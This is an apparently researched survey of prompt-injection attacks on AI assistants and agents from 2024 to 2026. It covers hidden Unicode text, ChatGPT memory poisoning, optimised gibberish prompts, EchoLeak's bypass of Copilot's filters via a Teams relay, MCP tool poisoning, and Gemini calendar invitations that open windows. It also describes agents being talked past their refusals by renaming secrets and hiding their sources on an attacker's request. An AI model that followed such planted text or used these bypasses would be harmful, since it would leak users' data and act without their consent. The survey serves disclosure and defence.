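Protection was still uneven in 2025, when Viktor Markopoulos tested several assistants for the security company FireTail. According to Android Authority, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible to hidden text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had protections. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos wrote under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks normal to the victim but contains hidden text for Gemini to read. FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025 and,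 according to Cyber Security News, published its findings after Google replied that it would take no action.

The best measurements of how often models obey hidden text come from *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Graves asked trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or any hint that hidden text was present, the models obeyed at most 1.1 per cent of the time. When they could run code, they obeyed between 0 and 11 per cent of the time. When Graves also told them about the hidden characters, some combinations of model and encoding reached 98 to 100 per cent, because the models wrote small programs to decode the text.

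These highest figures mainly show what the models can do. Graves put the hints in the system prompt, which someone who only sends an email does not control. But Rehberger's email to Copilot explained the encoding, so planted text may be able to supply part of the hint.

The results also differed by company. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters in every trial once it had tools and a hint, whereas GPT-5.2 almost never did but was susceptible to the two-character method. This does not necessarily contradict FireTail's finding that Claude was protected. Graves tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, and a chat product can remove the characters before its model receives them. Removing every invisible character would cause problems, because some Indian scripts and many emoji need them.

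### Bargury's demonstrations at Black Hat

Michael Bargury, who had left Microsoft and co-founded the security company Zenity, gave two talks on Copilot in early August 2024 at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. In one, he showed how developers using Copilot Studio, Microsoft's system for building custom assistants, could unknowingly create assistants that leak data. The other covered Microsoft 365 Copilot. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) explains that Bargury chose that product because it relies on access to companies' sensitive internal data.

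In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury (2024) argued that an attacker needs a way in, instructions that take control of the model, and a way to get data out or do other harm. He called the combination "remote copilot execution", a play on remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer.

Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations, only three of which begin with text from an attacker. In one of these three, Copilot finds sensitive data and leaks it through Bing search. Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, notes that the user triggers a data theft in one of the videos just by asking for a summary of an email with hidden text. Another demonstration changes the bank details in Copilot's answer but keeps the references to the genuine files, so an employee who glances at the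 sources before making a payment would find nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't need a way to send data out, since the victim sends the money. The third demonstration that begins with an attacker's text leads users to a phishing site.

In the other three demonstrations, the attacker has already taken over an employee's account. Bargury released a tool for such attacks, LOLCopilot, which uses Copilot to find the employee's closest colleagues, read their latest exchanges and write each of them a convincing message in the employee's style. According to Zenity's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), it worked with the default settings at any company that had Copilot. The headline of Lazzaro (2024), *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, refers to this kind of attack. An intruder with a stolen account could already read the mail and write to colleagues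 by hand, but Copilot added speed and a good imitation of the victim.

Zenity's materials give no reporting dates or fixes for the six demonstrations. The omission matters less for the LOLCopilot attacks, in which Copilot worked as designed for an account holder. Preventing them depends mostly on protecting accounts and limiting what each employee's assistant can search.

### A memory that leaks later conversations

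In all these cases, the hostile text had to enter the context each time it was used. OpenAI's memory feature, introduced in February 2024, let an attacker plant the text once. ChatGPT could now save facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and add them to the context of later conversations. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI extended the feature to free users and most paying customers at the start of September.

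ChatGPT saves a memory by making a tool call, and Rehberger found that text on a web page could trigger that call and plant false memories. He reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. That distinction has some logic if a false memory can only make ChatGPT give wrong or biased answers.

In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a version that stole data. Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how it worked in ChatGPT's Mac app. When the user asks ChatGPT to read a hostile page, text on the page makes it save a memory with an instruction to leak the latest messages through an image address in every answer. Each new conversation then starts with that instruction in its context and leaks in the same way, even if the user never visits the page again. Greshake and colleagues had shown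 a simpler form of this persistence on their mock assistant in 2023.

The theft was possible because OpenAI's 2023 check on image addresses ran only in the ChatGPT web page, and the company had since released Mac and Android apps without it. OpenAI added protection to the Mac app in September 2024, about 17 months after the first report of the image flaw, and Rehberger published his findings on 20 September.

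This fix stopped the app from sending messages out in image addresses, but web pages and documents could still write memories. Rehberger therefore advised users to check their memories for anything suspicious, or to use temporary chats, which have no access to saved memories. A user who updated the app without checking could still have the attacker's instruction in memory, and it would become dangerous again if someone found another way to send messages out.

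A commenter under Schneier (2024), *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, wondered whether this was a hack of ChatGPT or just the sort of weakness that browser makers fix every week. A browser update normally removes the weakness, whereas OpenAI had blocked only one way to exploit the weakness in ChatGPT. Researchers found other ways, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* later used a shared file to store instructions in ChatGPT's memory that again leaked data whenever the user asked a question.

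### Imprompter and unreadable prompts

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that a computer can produce attack prompts that look like gibberish, whereas people could usually understand the planted text in the attacks above, at least after decoding the invisible characters. In the paper's example, a job applicant copies a jumble of word fragments in several languages from a website that promises to improve cover letters. The applicant runs this prompt, gets an apparently empty answer and moves on, but the answer contains an invisible image whose address carries the applicant's name, contact details and other personal data to the attacker.

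The researchers began with an instruction in ordinary English and had a program replace it piece by piece. The program looked for the prompt *x* with the lowest value of

L(*x*) = −(1/N) Σ [log P(*y* | *c*, *x*) + λ log P(*y*₀ | *c*, *x*)]

Here *c* is one of N sample conversations, *y* is the tool call the attacker wants after that conversation, and P is the probability that the model writes it. The second term gives extra weight, set by λ, to *y*₀, the fixed opening of the tool call, because a single wrong character there can stop the call from working.

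Because trying every possible replacement would take far too long, the program used the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the result, to choose promising replacements for each token. It tested a sample of these, kept the best and repeated the process, usually for less than a day in total. The researchers could make the prompt unreadable by excluding English words from the replacements. The underlying method came from earlier research on jailbreaking.

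Calculating gradients requires access to a model's internal weights, which companies often keep private. The researchers therefore developed their prompts on published models from Mistral, a French AI company, and the makers of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. They then tried the prompts on ChatGLM itself and on Mistral's chatbot, LeChat. For the personal data test, they used 25 real conversations about jobs, visas and similar applications, replacing redacted details with invented ones. They compared the optimised prompts with a plain English instruction.

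| Product and prompt | Produced a working image address | Extracted items that were personal data | Share of the personal data extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44.0% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, better optimised prompt | 92.0% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40.0% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The last two columns count only the attempts that produced a working address. The optimised prompts were much more reliable at triggering the leak, though what they extracted was often less accurate. A second optimised prompt produced a working address on ChatGLM 96 per cent of the time but extracted no personal data. The paper's abstract gives LeChat a success rate of nearly 80 per cent, but that figure matches the accuracy on the published model (79.8 per cent), not on the product (70.4 per cent).

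In a separate test on 98 general conversations, the prompts produced a working web address 84.7 per cent of the time on LeChat and 99 per cent on ChatGLM. The researchers also tested an agent they had built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the prompts triggered its web browser in about 80 per cent of attempts. Meta's own assistant was unsuitable as a target because it had no general tool for opening web addresses and removed any that the model wrote. Altered photographs worked about as often on a small Google model that can process images, but the researchers did not try them on a commercial product.

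Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the flaw on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from displaying outside images. The researchers confirmed that this worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September and had to try several channels to get a response. Around the time they released the paper in October, the team replied that it had started work on the problem. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, considered the disguise the new part of the research and thought every chat product should restrict images as Mistral had.

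Mistral's fix blocked the route used to send data out, but did not make its model resistant to optimised prompts. A filter that rejects strange-looking text might catch some of them, but Fu and colleagues doubted it would be reliable, because other researchers had produced disguised prompts that look statistically normal, as well as harmless prompts that look strange. They were less sure that their own method would work against a company that publishes no similar model, because an attacker would have no gradients to guide the search.

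## EchoLeak and theft without a click, January to June 2025

Rehberger's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot stole data only if the victim clicked a link. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the start-up Aim Security, reported an attack on the same product that needed no click, which it called EchoLeak. The team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, describes how one email from any outside address could get past four recommended safeguards and make Copilot give away private data.

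Zero-click means that the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant as usual. The employee did not have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question at some point. In Ravia's account, the email had no effect until a question led Copilot to retrieve it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in their academic case study *EchoLeak*, also assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. Goldman, however, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests that the theft could begin as soon as the message arrived.

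The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details such as the user's name. Ravia's claim is narrower than Cybersecurity Dive's report that everything Copilot could access was potentially at risk. An employee who asked about parental leave might expose a personnel file, but not a merger plan that Copilot had no reason to fetch.

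Rehberger had extracted data from Bing Chat and ChatGPT in 2023, so Reddy and Gujral overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial use. Ravia makes the more limited claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile page or file, or could steal only very restricted data.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

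The first safeguard was a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise planted instructions and stop them from reaching Copilot's language model. Aim's researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the employee who received it, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ravia says this got past the classifier easily and blames a shortage of realistic training examples. But more examples might not have been enough, because ordinary office email is full of instructions, such as requests to collect some figures and keep the message confidential, that become dangerous only when an assistant carries them out.

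In a July account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) describes such classifiers as probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot catch every one. It therefore adds what it calls deterministic defences, which should block a particular kind of harm whatever the model writes.

One of these removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. Microsoft's filter recognised only the usual Markdown link, in which the address comes straight after the words the user clicks. Markdown also has a less common reference form, in which those words are followed by a label, and the address appears beside the same label elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. Aim's email made Copilot write a reference link to the attacker's server with private data in the address, and the filter did not remove it.

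The victim would still have had to click that link, so the researchers tried an image, which a browser requests automatically. The filter also missed images written in reference form.

The browser still blocked the image, because Copilot's Content Security Policy did not allow the attacker's address. Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat had allowed images from only four addresses. The Copilot policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover all the subdomains of a domain. The researchers searched these approved sites for a service that would fetch a page from elsewhere on request.

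They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company websites and shared files, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Microsoft's workplace chat service Teams, didn't require the victim to accept anything. The browser requested an image from Teams, and the request contained the attacker's address with the stolen data attached. Microsoft's server then sent the data to the attacker's server.

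Teams made the second request, to the attacker's address, from its own server, where the policy did not apply. Willison (2025) calls the Teams address an open redirect, but a redirect would have sent the browser itself to the attacker's address, and the policy would have blocked it. Rehberger had got past Google's policy in a similar way in 2023, but he wrote the relay himself, whereas Microsoft had already built this one.

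The last safeguard was Copilot's list of sources, since an employee might have become suspicious on seeing a stranger's email cited in an answer about company leave. The attacker therefore asked the email's recipient, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the list. The safeguard relied on Copilot to list its sources accurately even while it was following the attacker's instructions. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

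### Getting Copilot to retrieve the email

The attack depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds only the passages that best match the user's question to the context.

Many such systems search by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A specially trained model produces these lists so that texts with related meanings get similar ones. The software makes an embedding of the question and compares it with those of the stored passages, usually by cosine similarity:

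sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is the embedding of a passage. The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The software then retrieves the few passages with the highest scores.

A short email has one embedding, so it is close to only a narrow range of questions. Ravia's solution, which he calls "RAG spraying", spreads the attack over many embeddings. An attacker can send many emails, or one very long email that the software divides into passages, each with its own embedding. Aim chose the long email. Each part began with a heading promising a complete guide to a topic employees often ask about, such as joining the company or taking leave, and then repeated the same instructions.

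The researchers had first considered making copies of the text with random changes, such as replacing an s with a 5. They expected the language model to understand the altered copies even though the embeddings would differ. In tests on text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI now lists as an older model, they found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7. Ravia calls this very low and notes that the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" have a higher similarity to each other.

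This model's scores seem to fall only near the top of the scale from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.7 may not be high for it. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports a score of 0.7007 for a sentence about a recession and another about tulips. A contributor to a second thread, *Embedding Results Scale Seems Off*, puts all the model's scores between 0.7 and 1. These reports are informal, but they fit Ravia's comparison.

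Other models differ just as much in what a score means. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the scores of six of them with people's ratings of sentence similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 for three of the models, but only about 0.2 for two others.

Aim's figure therefore shows that random changes can move a text about as far from the original as an unrelated text is. It does not show that an attacker's email would be retrieved more often, because the researchers compared the text with its own altered copy, not with questions employees might ask. A copy that moves away from the original does not necessarily move towards any of those questions. The 0.7 is also the lowest score they report. They did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it used embeddings at all, so they settled for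 the headings.

Ravia says the headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. The best measurements are in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), which did not test Copilot. Chang, Bao and colleagues added one malicious text to each of 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and searched them with ordinary questions. The malicious text alone never appeared in the top five results. Putting the expected question in front of it, roughly as Aim did with its headings, helped on some collections, but on one the text reached the top five only about 20 per cent of the time.

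A computer-generated prefix worked much better. The researchers' program tried 5,000 random prefixes, kept the highest-scoring 20%, made the tokens in them more likely in the next round and repeated this 30 times. On seven of the collections, a prefix of only five to ten tokens put the malicious text in the top five results almost every time. With a commercial embedding model, this could cost as little as $0.21 per question.

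The method has two limits that matter for a product like Copilot. First, the attacker must be able to query the embedding model or a similar one, and a prefix made for one small model worked only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's. Second, the attack was harder when a collection already contained many documents close to the question, so a company with dozens of genuine guides to parental leave would probably have been a harder target for Aim's email than one with none.

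### The idea of an LLM scope violation

Aim argues that EchoLeak belongs to a new class of attack, the "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the company has low privileges, so it should not be able to draw on the company's internal documents.

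Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix suid program, which runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it, so someone with few permissions may be able to misuse it to reach protected files. This is a standard example of a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Willison regards EchoLeak as ordinary prompt injection and sees no need for a new term.

Ravia argues for the term by analogy with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Programmers had long known about these, but Ravia argues that naming one kind, the stack overflow, was important in developing a specific protection against it, a marker value in memory that reveals the overwriting. A narrower name for EchoLeak might help in the same way. A check on whether outside text is drawing on internal data would avoid Aim's classifier problem, because it would not depend on how an email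 is worded. Software could, for example, label every passage by origin and refuse to send internal data anywhere while outside text is in the context.

The definition is harder to apply to everyday work. An employee who asks whether a supplier's email agrees with the contract wants Copilot to combine outside text with internal data. Only the employee's consent separates this from a violation, and people rarely spell it out. The software also cannot easily trace a sentence the model wrote to the passage that caused it.

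The term "scope violation" has already become blurred. Goldman explains it as a model exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle, but Copilot was authorised to read everything that EchoLeak could steal. The problem was that it followed the attacker's instructions. Aim's term usefully describes a rule that designers could enforce outside the model, but it adds little to the confused deputy as an explanation of why the attack worked. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since Ravia's account advertises the company's protection against scope violations.

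### Five months from report to publication

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Microsoft and Aim Security made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw, and said it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about a new kind of problem.

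Aim could have published after the customary 90 days but waited until the fix was complete. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) quotes Tim Erlin of the security company Wallarm, who thought both sides had handled the disclosure well. But the delay meant that companies went on using a vulnerable product for months without knowing it. PromptArmor had published early so that Slack's customers could change their settings, but Aim knew of no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak. An early warning would have alerted attackers and left customers with little choice except to stop using Copilot.

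The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record with added data, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and marked the flaw as affecting only a hosted service. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published the record only for transparency. Microsoft had promised in 2024 to publish such records for critical cloud flaws. This CVE became the first widely noted one for a zero-click leak from an AI agent.

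Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), and the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both rated it as an easy attack over the internet that needs no account and seriously damages confidentiality. Microsoft scored it higher because it also judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could make limited changes to data. Both recorded that the attack needed no user interaction, so neither counted the employee's question to Copilot as interaction.

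Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence that anyone had been targeted. Microsoft was in the best position to know, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams server. It did not say in its public statement what it had checked, and customers would have struggled to check for themselves because Copilot's answers did not cite the email.

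### Narrow and broad repairs

Microsoft told reporters only that it had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes reference links and embedded images from outside material, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. They relied on public information and tested none of this.

Removing reference links closes a gap in one filter, and blocking the Teams relay would be just as narrow a fix, since an attacker could look for another approved service that fetches pages. Keeping outside messages from Copilot when it answers questions about internal matters is a much broader fix, because it removes the untrusted content from Willison's lethal trifecta however the attacker words the email or tries to send the data out. But it also makes Copilot less useful to employees who deal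 with customers.

Microsoft wrote in its July account that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants. For example, after Rehberger's report on Markdown images, it also blocked certain untrusted links. EchoLeak casts some doubt on this claim, because the reference form is a standard part of Markdown and the filter had missed it for both links and images. The team that found EchoLeak later published further findings under the name ReLeak.

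The July account also recommends limiting the damage when an injection succeeds. For example, companies can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Doing this beforehand might have reduced what attackers could steal through EchoLeak, but it would not have stopped the attack. In separate guidance, Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it.

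Reddy and Gujral suggest which general measures would have stopped the attack, though their assessment is theoretical. They expect that tagging outside text as untrusted would not have prevented zero-click theft by itself, but that a stricter Content Security Policy would have, as would a server that loads only images whose addresses the vendor has digitally signed. Neither would stop a user from clicking a link, so the link filter would still have to recognise every form of link.

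Microsoft (2026) announced a broader defence in July 2026. Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would detect messages containing prompt injections and quarantine those it identified with the highest confidence. Microsoft turned this on by default for customers with its more advanced plans. It can stop a hostile email before any assistant reads it, however the attacker plans to get the data out, but it still has to identify the email as hostile. Aim had got past Copilot's classifier by making its instructions look like ordinary office correspondence.

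## Connectors, coding agents and unauthorised actions in 2025

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak by itself because it controlled what Copilot could read and where Copilot could send data. But during 2025 many users assembled their own agents, connecting one company's model to services from several others. They commonly did this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Potters (2025) reports in *Model Context Protocol Tool Poisoning Attacks* that OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and compares the standard to USB-C, a single plug that fits many devices.

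MCP connects an agent to a service through a program called an MCP server. The server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The agent's software adds the descriptions to the model's context so the model can choose a tool. When the model writes a tool call, the software passes it to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

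Suppose Anna, the bookkeeper, connects her agent to three servers. One gives it private data by reading her firm's files, another brings in untrusted content by showing customers' support requests, and the third provides an exit channel by posting messages. Together they form the lethal trifecta, although no supplier chose to build it and none of them can see the other two connections. Willison warned that MCP tools can easily create this combination. *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Embrace the Red's announcement of a series on AI flaws, compares MCP with ChatGPT's plugins of 2023 and argues that MCP turned a narrow approach into an ecosystem that encourages insecure design.

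Most of these products relied mainly on human approval for protection, with the software asking the user before it executed a tool call. Researchers spent much of 2025 finding ways around this.

### Instructions in a tool's description

An attacker who supplies an MCP server can put instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, calls this tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a tool that supposedly added two numbers.

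The description contained instructions for the model to read two files before using the tool and to pass their contents to it as an extra input. One file held passwords for the user's other connectors, and the second was a private key for logging in to other computers. The description also included an instruction to keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent read the files and sent the contents to the researchers' server.

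Cursor asked for approval first, but its dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the key, so the request looked to the user like ordinary addition.

This attack requires the victim to install a malicious server. If that server runs on the victim's computer, it may be able to read the files without using the model, as any malicious program could. Tool poisoning is more useful to an attacker whose server runs elsewhere and has no access to those files.

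Invariant Labs also showed that a poisoned description can change how an agent uses other suppliers' tools, which it calls shadowing. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered only the adding tool. The adding tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker. The agent never used the malicious tool, so the user saw only a call to the trusted one.

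A server's owner can change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull", so checking a server before installing it isn't enough. The company recommends that agents show users the full descriptions and record a digital fingerprint of each one to detect changes. It also recommends limits on how data moves between servers, and sells software that enforces them. The fingerprint is the simplest of these measures, but it doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start.

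### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' second finding involved GitHub's own MCP server rather than a malicious one. This server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so it can open the user's private repositories as well as the public ones. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally report a problem, called an issue, in a public repository.

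Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner posted an attack disguised as an issue in a public repository for a Pac-Man game. In the issue, they complained that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for information about the author's other projects. The owner then asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, to look at the open issues. Claude read the issue, opened the owner's private repositories and put what it found there into a proposed change to the public one, where anybody could read it. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary.

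Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the GitHub MCP server alone has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It can read private repositories, take in issues written by strangers and publish text, so a user who installed nothing else would still be at risk.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking can prevent the attack. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner suspect that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. They used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to show that safety training did not prevent the leak, but they give no success rate.

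Each tool worked as GitHub had designed it, so the researchers did not consider this a flaw in the server's code. They argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. They proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this attack because an agent that had read the Pac-Man issues could not then open a private project. But a programmer working across two repositories would have to start a new session at every switch.

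In August GitHub (2025) added a narrower protection. Its server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, before they are sent. This blocks a damaging kind of leak without limiting what an agent can read. It would probably not have caught anything in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad is not a credential.

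### From a support email to a programmer's secrets

The GitHub attacker had to post in public, but many companies let outsiders write into their internal systems by email. Customers email questions to a support service such as Zendesk, which can automatically copy them as tickets into Jira, where programmers track their work. A programmer who has connected Jira to Cursor can then ask Cursor's agent to deal with a ticket.

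Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack by this route. In a ticket, Marina Simakov asked for API keys stored in the programmer's repository. Cursor refused, noting in its reasoning that it should not search for or expose sensitive data. Simakov then replaced the term "API key" with "apple" and described what the string of characters looked like. This time the agent found a login token and sent it out.

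The agent could send the token in a web request or in a comment on the Jira ticket. If the company had set Jira to copy comments back to Zendesk, the attacker could receive the token as a reply to the support request.

Simakov then tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials stored outside the repository. Cursor's External-File Protection setting did not stop the agent from reading such files. The agent refused several times, then complied with a ticket that called the credentials "waffles". Simakov had switched off automatic execution as a precaution, so the agent waited for approval before sending them.

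The refusals show that the model had been trained to protect secrets, but changing the name was enough to get past that training. Similarly, the slides *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025) report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes refused to send data to web addresses associated with security testing but always complied when Rehberger used an unfamiliar address of his own.

Zenity calls the attack zero-click, though the programmer must ask Cursor about the ticket, which is ordinary use, and must have turned on auto-run, which lets the agent act without approval. Simakov considers auto-run common because approving every tool call is exhausting. Willison writes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that the agent will follow the planted instructions at least some of the time.

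Zenity reported the attack on 27 June 2025. Cursor's team replied three days later that this was "a known issue" and that servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk. The team advised users to review each server, connect only to those with trusted content, and list sensitive files that the agent should ignore. Zenity published its findings on 1 August, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

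Cursor's advice amounts to removing the untrusted content, which Willison considers very difficult because attackers have many ways to get text in front of a model. It is especially hard in this case because the programmer had connected Jira, a well-known product that their employer used, and may not have known that strangers' emails ended up there. Zenity also recommends the list of ignored files, but warns that it doesn't guarantee protection.

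### Calendar invitations that open windows

These attacks were all aimed at stealing data. The main 2025 demonstration of unauthorised actions is *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The researchers used Gemini to open windows and turn on a boiler and lights in a home with internet-connected devices.

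The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers think most people keep the default. An attacker the victim already knows, such as a former partner, could also get past the known-senders setting.

In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans the task and calls on specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Google had tried to contain attacks by letting only the orchestrator start another agent and by keeping each agent's context private. However, the calendar agent has to give the orchestrator the titles of the user's events, including any written by the attacker.

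The home attack took two turns of conversation:

1. The user asks Gemini about the week's events, and the title enters the orchestrator's context. It tells Gemini to do nothing until the user says something like "thanks".
2. The user reads the list and thanks Gemini. The orchestrator then calls the home agent, which opens the window.

Some systems do not let an agent change its plan after it has read untrusted material. Brodt and colleagues explain that delayed triggering gets around this protection by moving the action to a later turn, when the model makes a new plan with the attacker's text still in its context. Rehberger had already used the method to plant false memories in Gemini.

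On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. The researchers made it join a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and open a web page that revealed the phone's rough location from its internet address. In another test, Gemini put the titles of six meetings into a web address and opened it in the browser, which gave the attacker a way to get data out through an app other than Gemini. The paper lists 14 scenarios but describes no separate experiment for three of them: phishing, disinformation and a worm that would spread by email.

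### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk assessment standard from the car industry. They rated each attack's impact by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they took the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and how much the victim has to do. By their criteria, most of the attacks come to

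(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4. A table then combines impact and likelihood into a single risk rating.

| Outcome | Rating without the proposed defences | Rating with them |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
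| Abusive messages, turning on the boiler or lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 outcomes (71 per cent, although the paper gives 73) are rated high or worse. If the attacks were slightly harder, with any of the six scores one point lower, their likelihood would drop from "very likely" to "likely", but all ten outcomes would still be rated at least high.

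The label "very likely" is misleading, however, because the six scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt. The paper's ratings are good evidence that an ordinary attacker could try this with a laptop and an email address, but none of the scores covers how often Gemini obeys the planted text, and the paper gives no success rates.

The ratings in the last column are less reliable. They assume a combination of defences, including isolation between agents, extra confirmations, and a check that compares the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside text, but nobody attacked a version of Gemini that had them. The researchers estimated that an attacker facing these defences would need a cluster of specialised processors, expert knowledge of AI and several months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If an attacker needed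 less than a month, the score would rise to 1.33, and opening the windows would again be a high risk.

### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and met them online on 6 March. The paper appeared in August, with a statement from Google in an appendix.

By then, Google had made Gemini ask for confirmation before risky operations, such as controlling devices or acting across several apps. It had also improved its filter for suspicious web addresses and added a classifier to detect planted instructions. Google says it reran the researchers' prompts and many variations to check that the defences worked, but gives no figures.

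Google calls the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, which understates them, because the researchers had filmed attacks on the real product using their own accounts. Otherwise, Google took the report seriously. Its requests for user confirmation address the problem more directly than a classifier does, since they apply however the attacker words the invitation. But they rely on the user noticing that Gemini is asking about a window when the conversation was about meetings, and how well people do this is a question for later tests of defences.

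### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product almost every day. He planned more than 20 posts for the series, which he called the Month of AI Bugs, and Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29.

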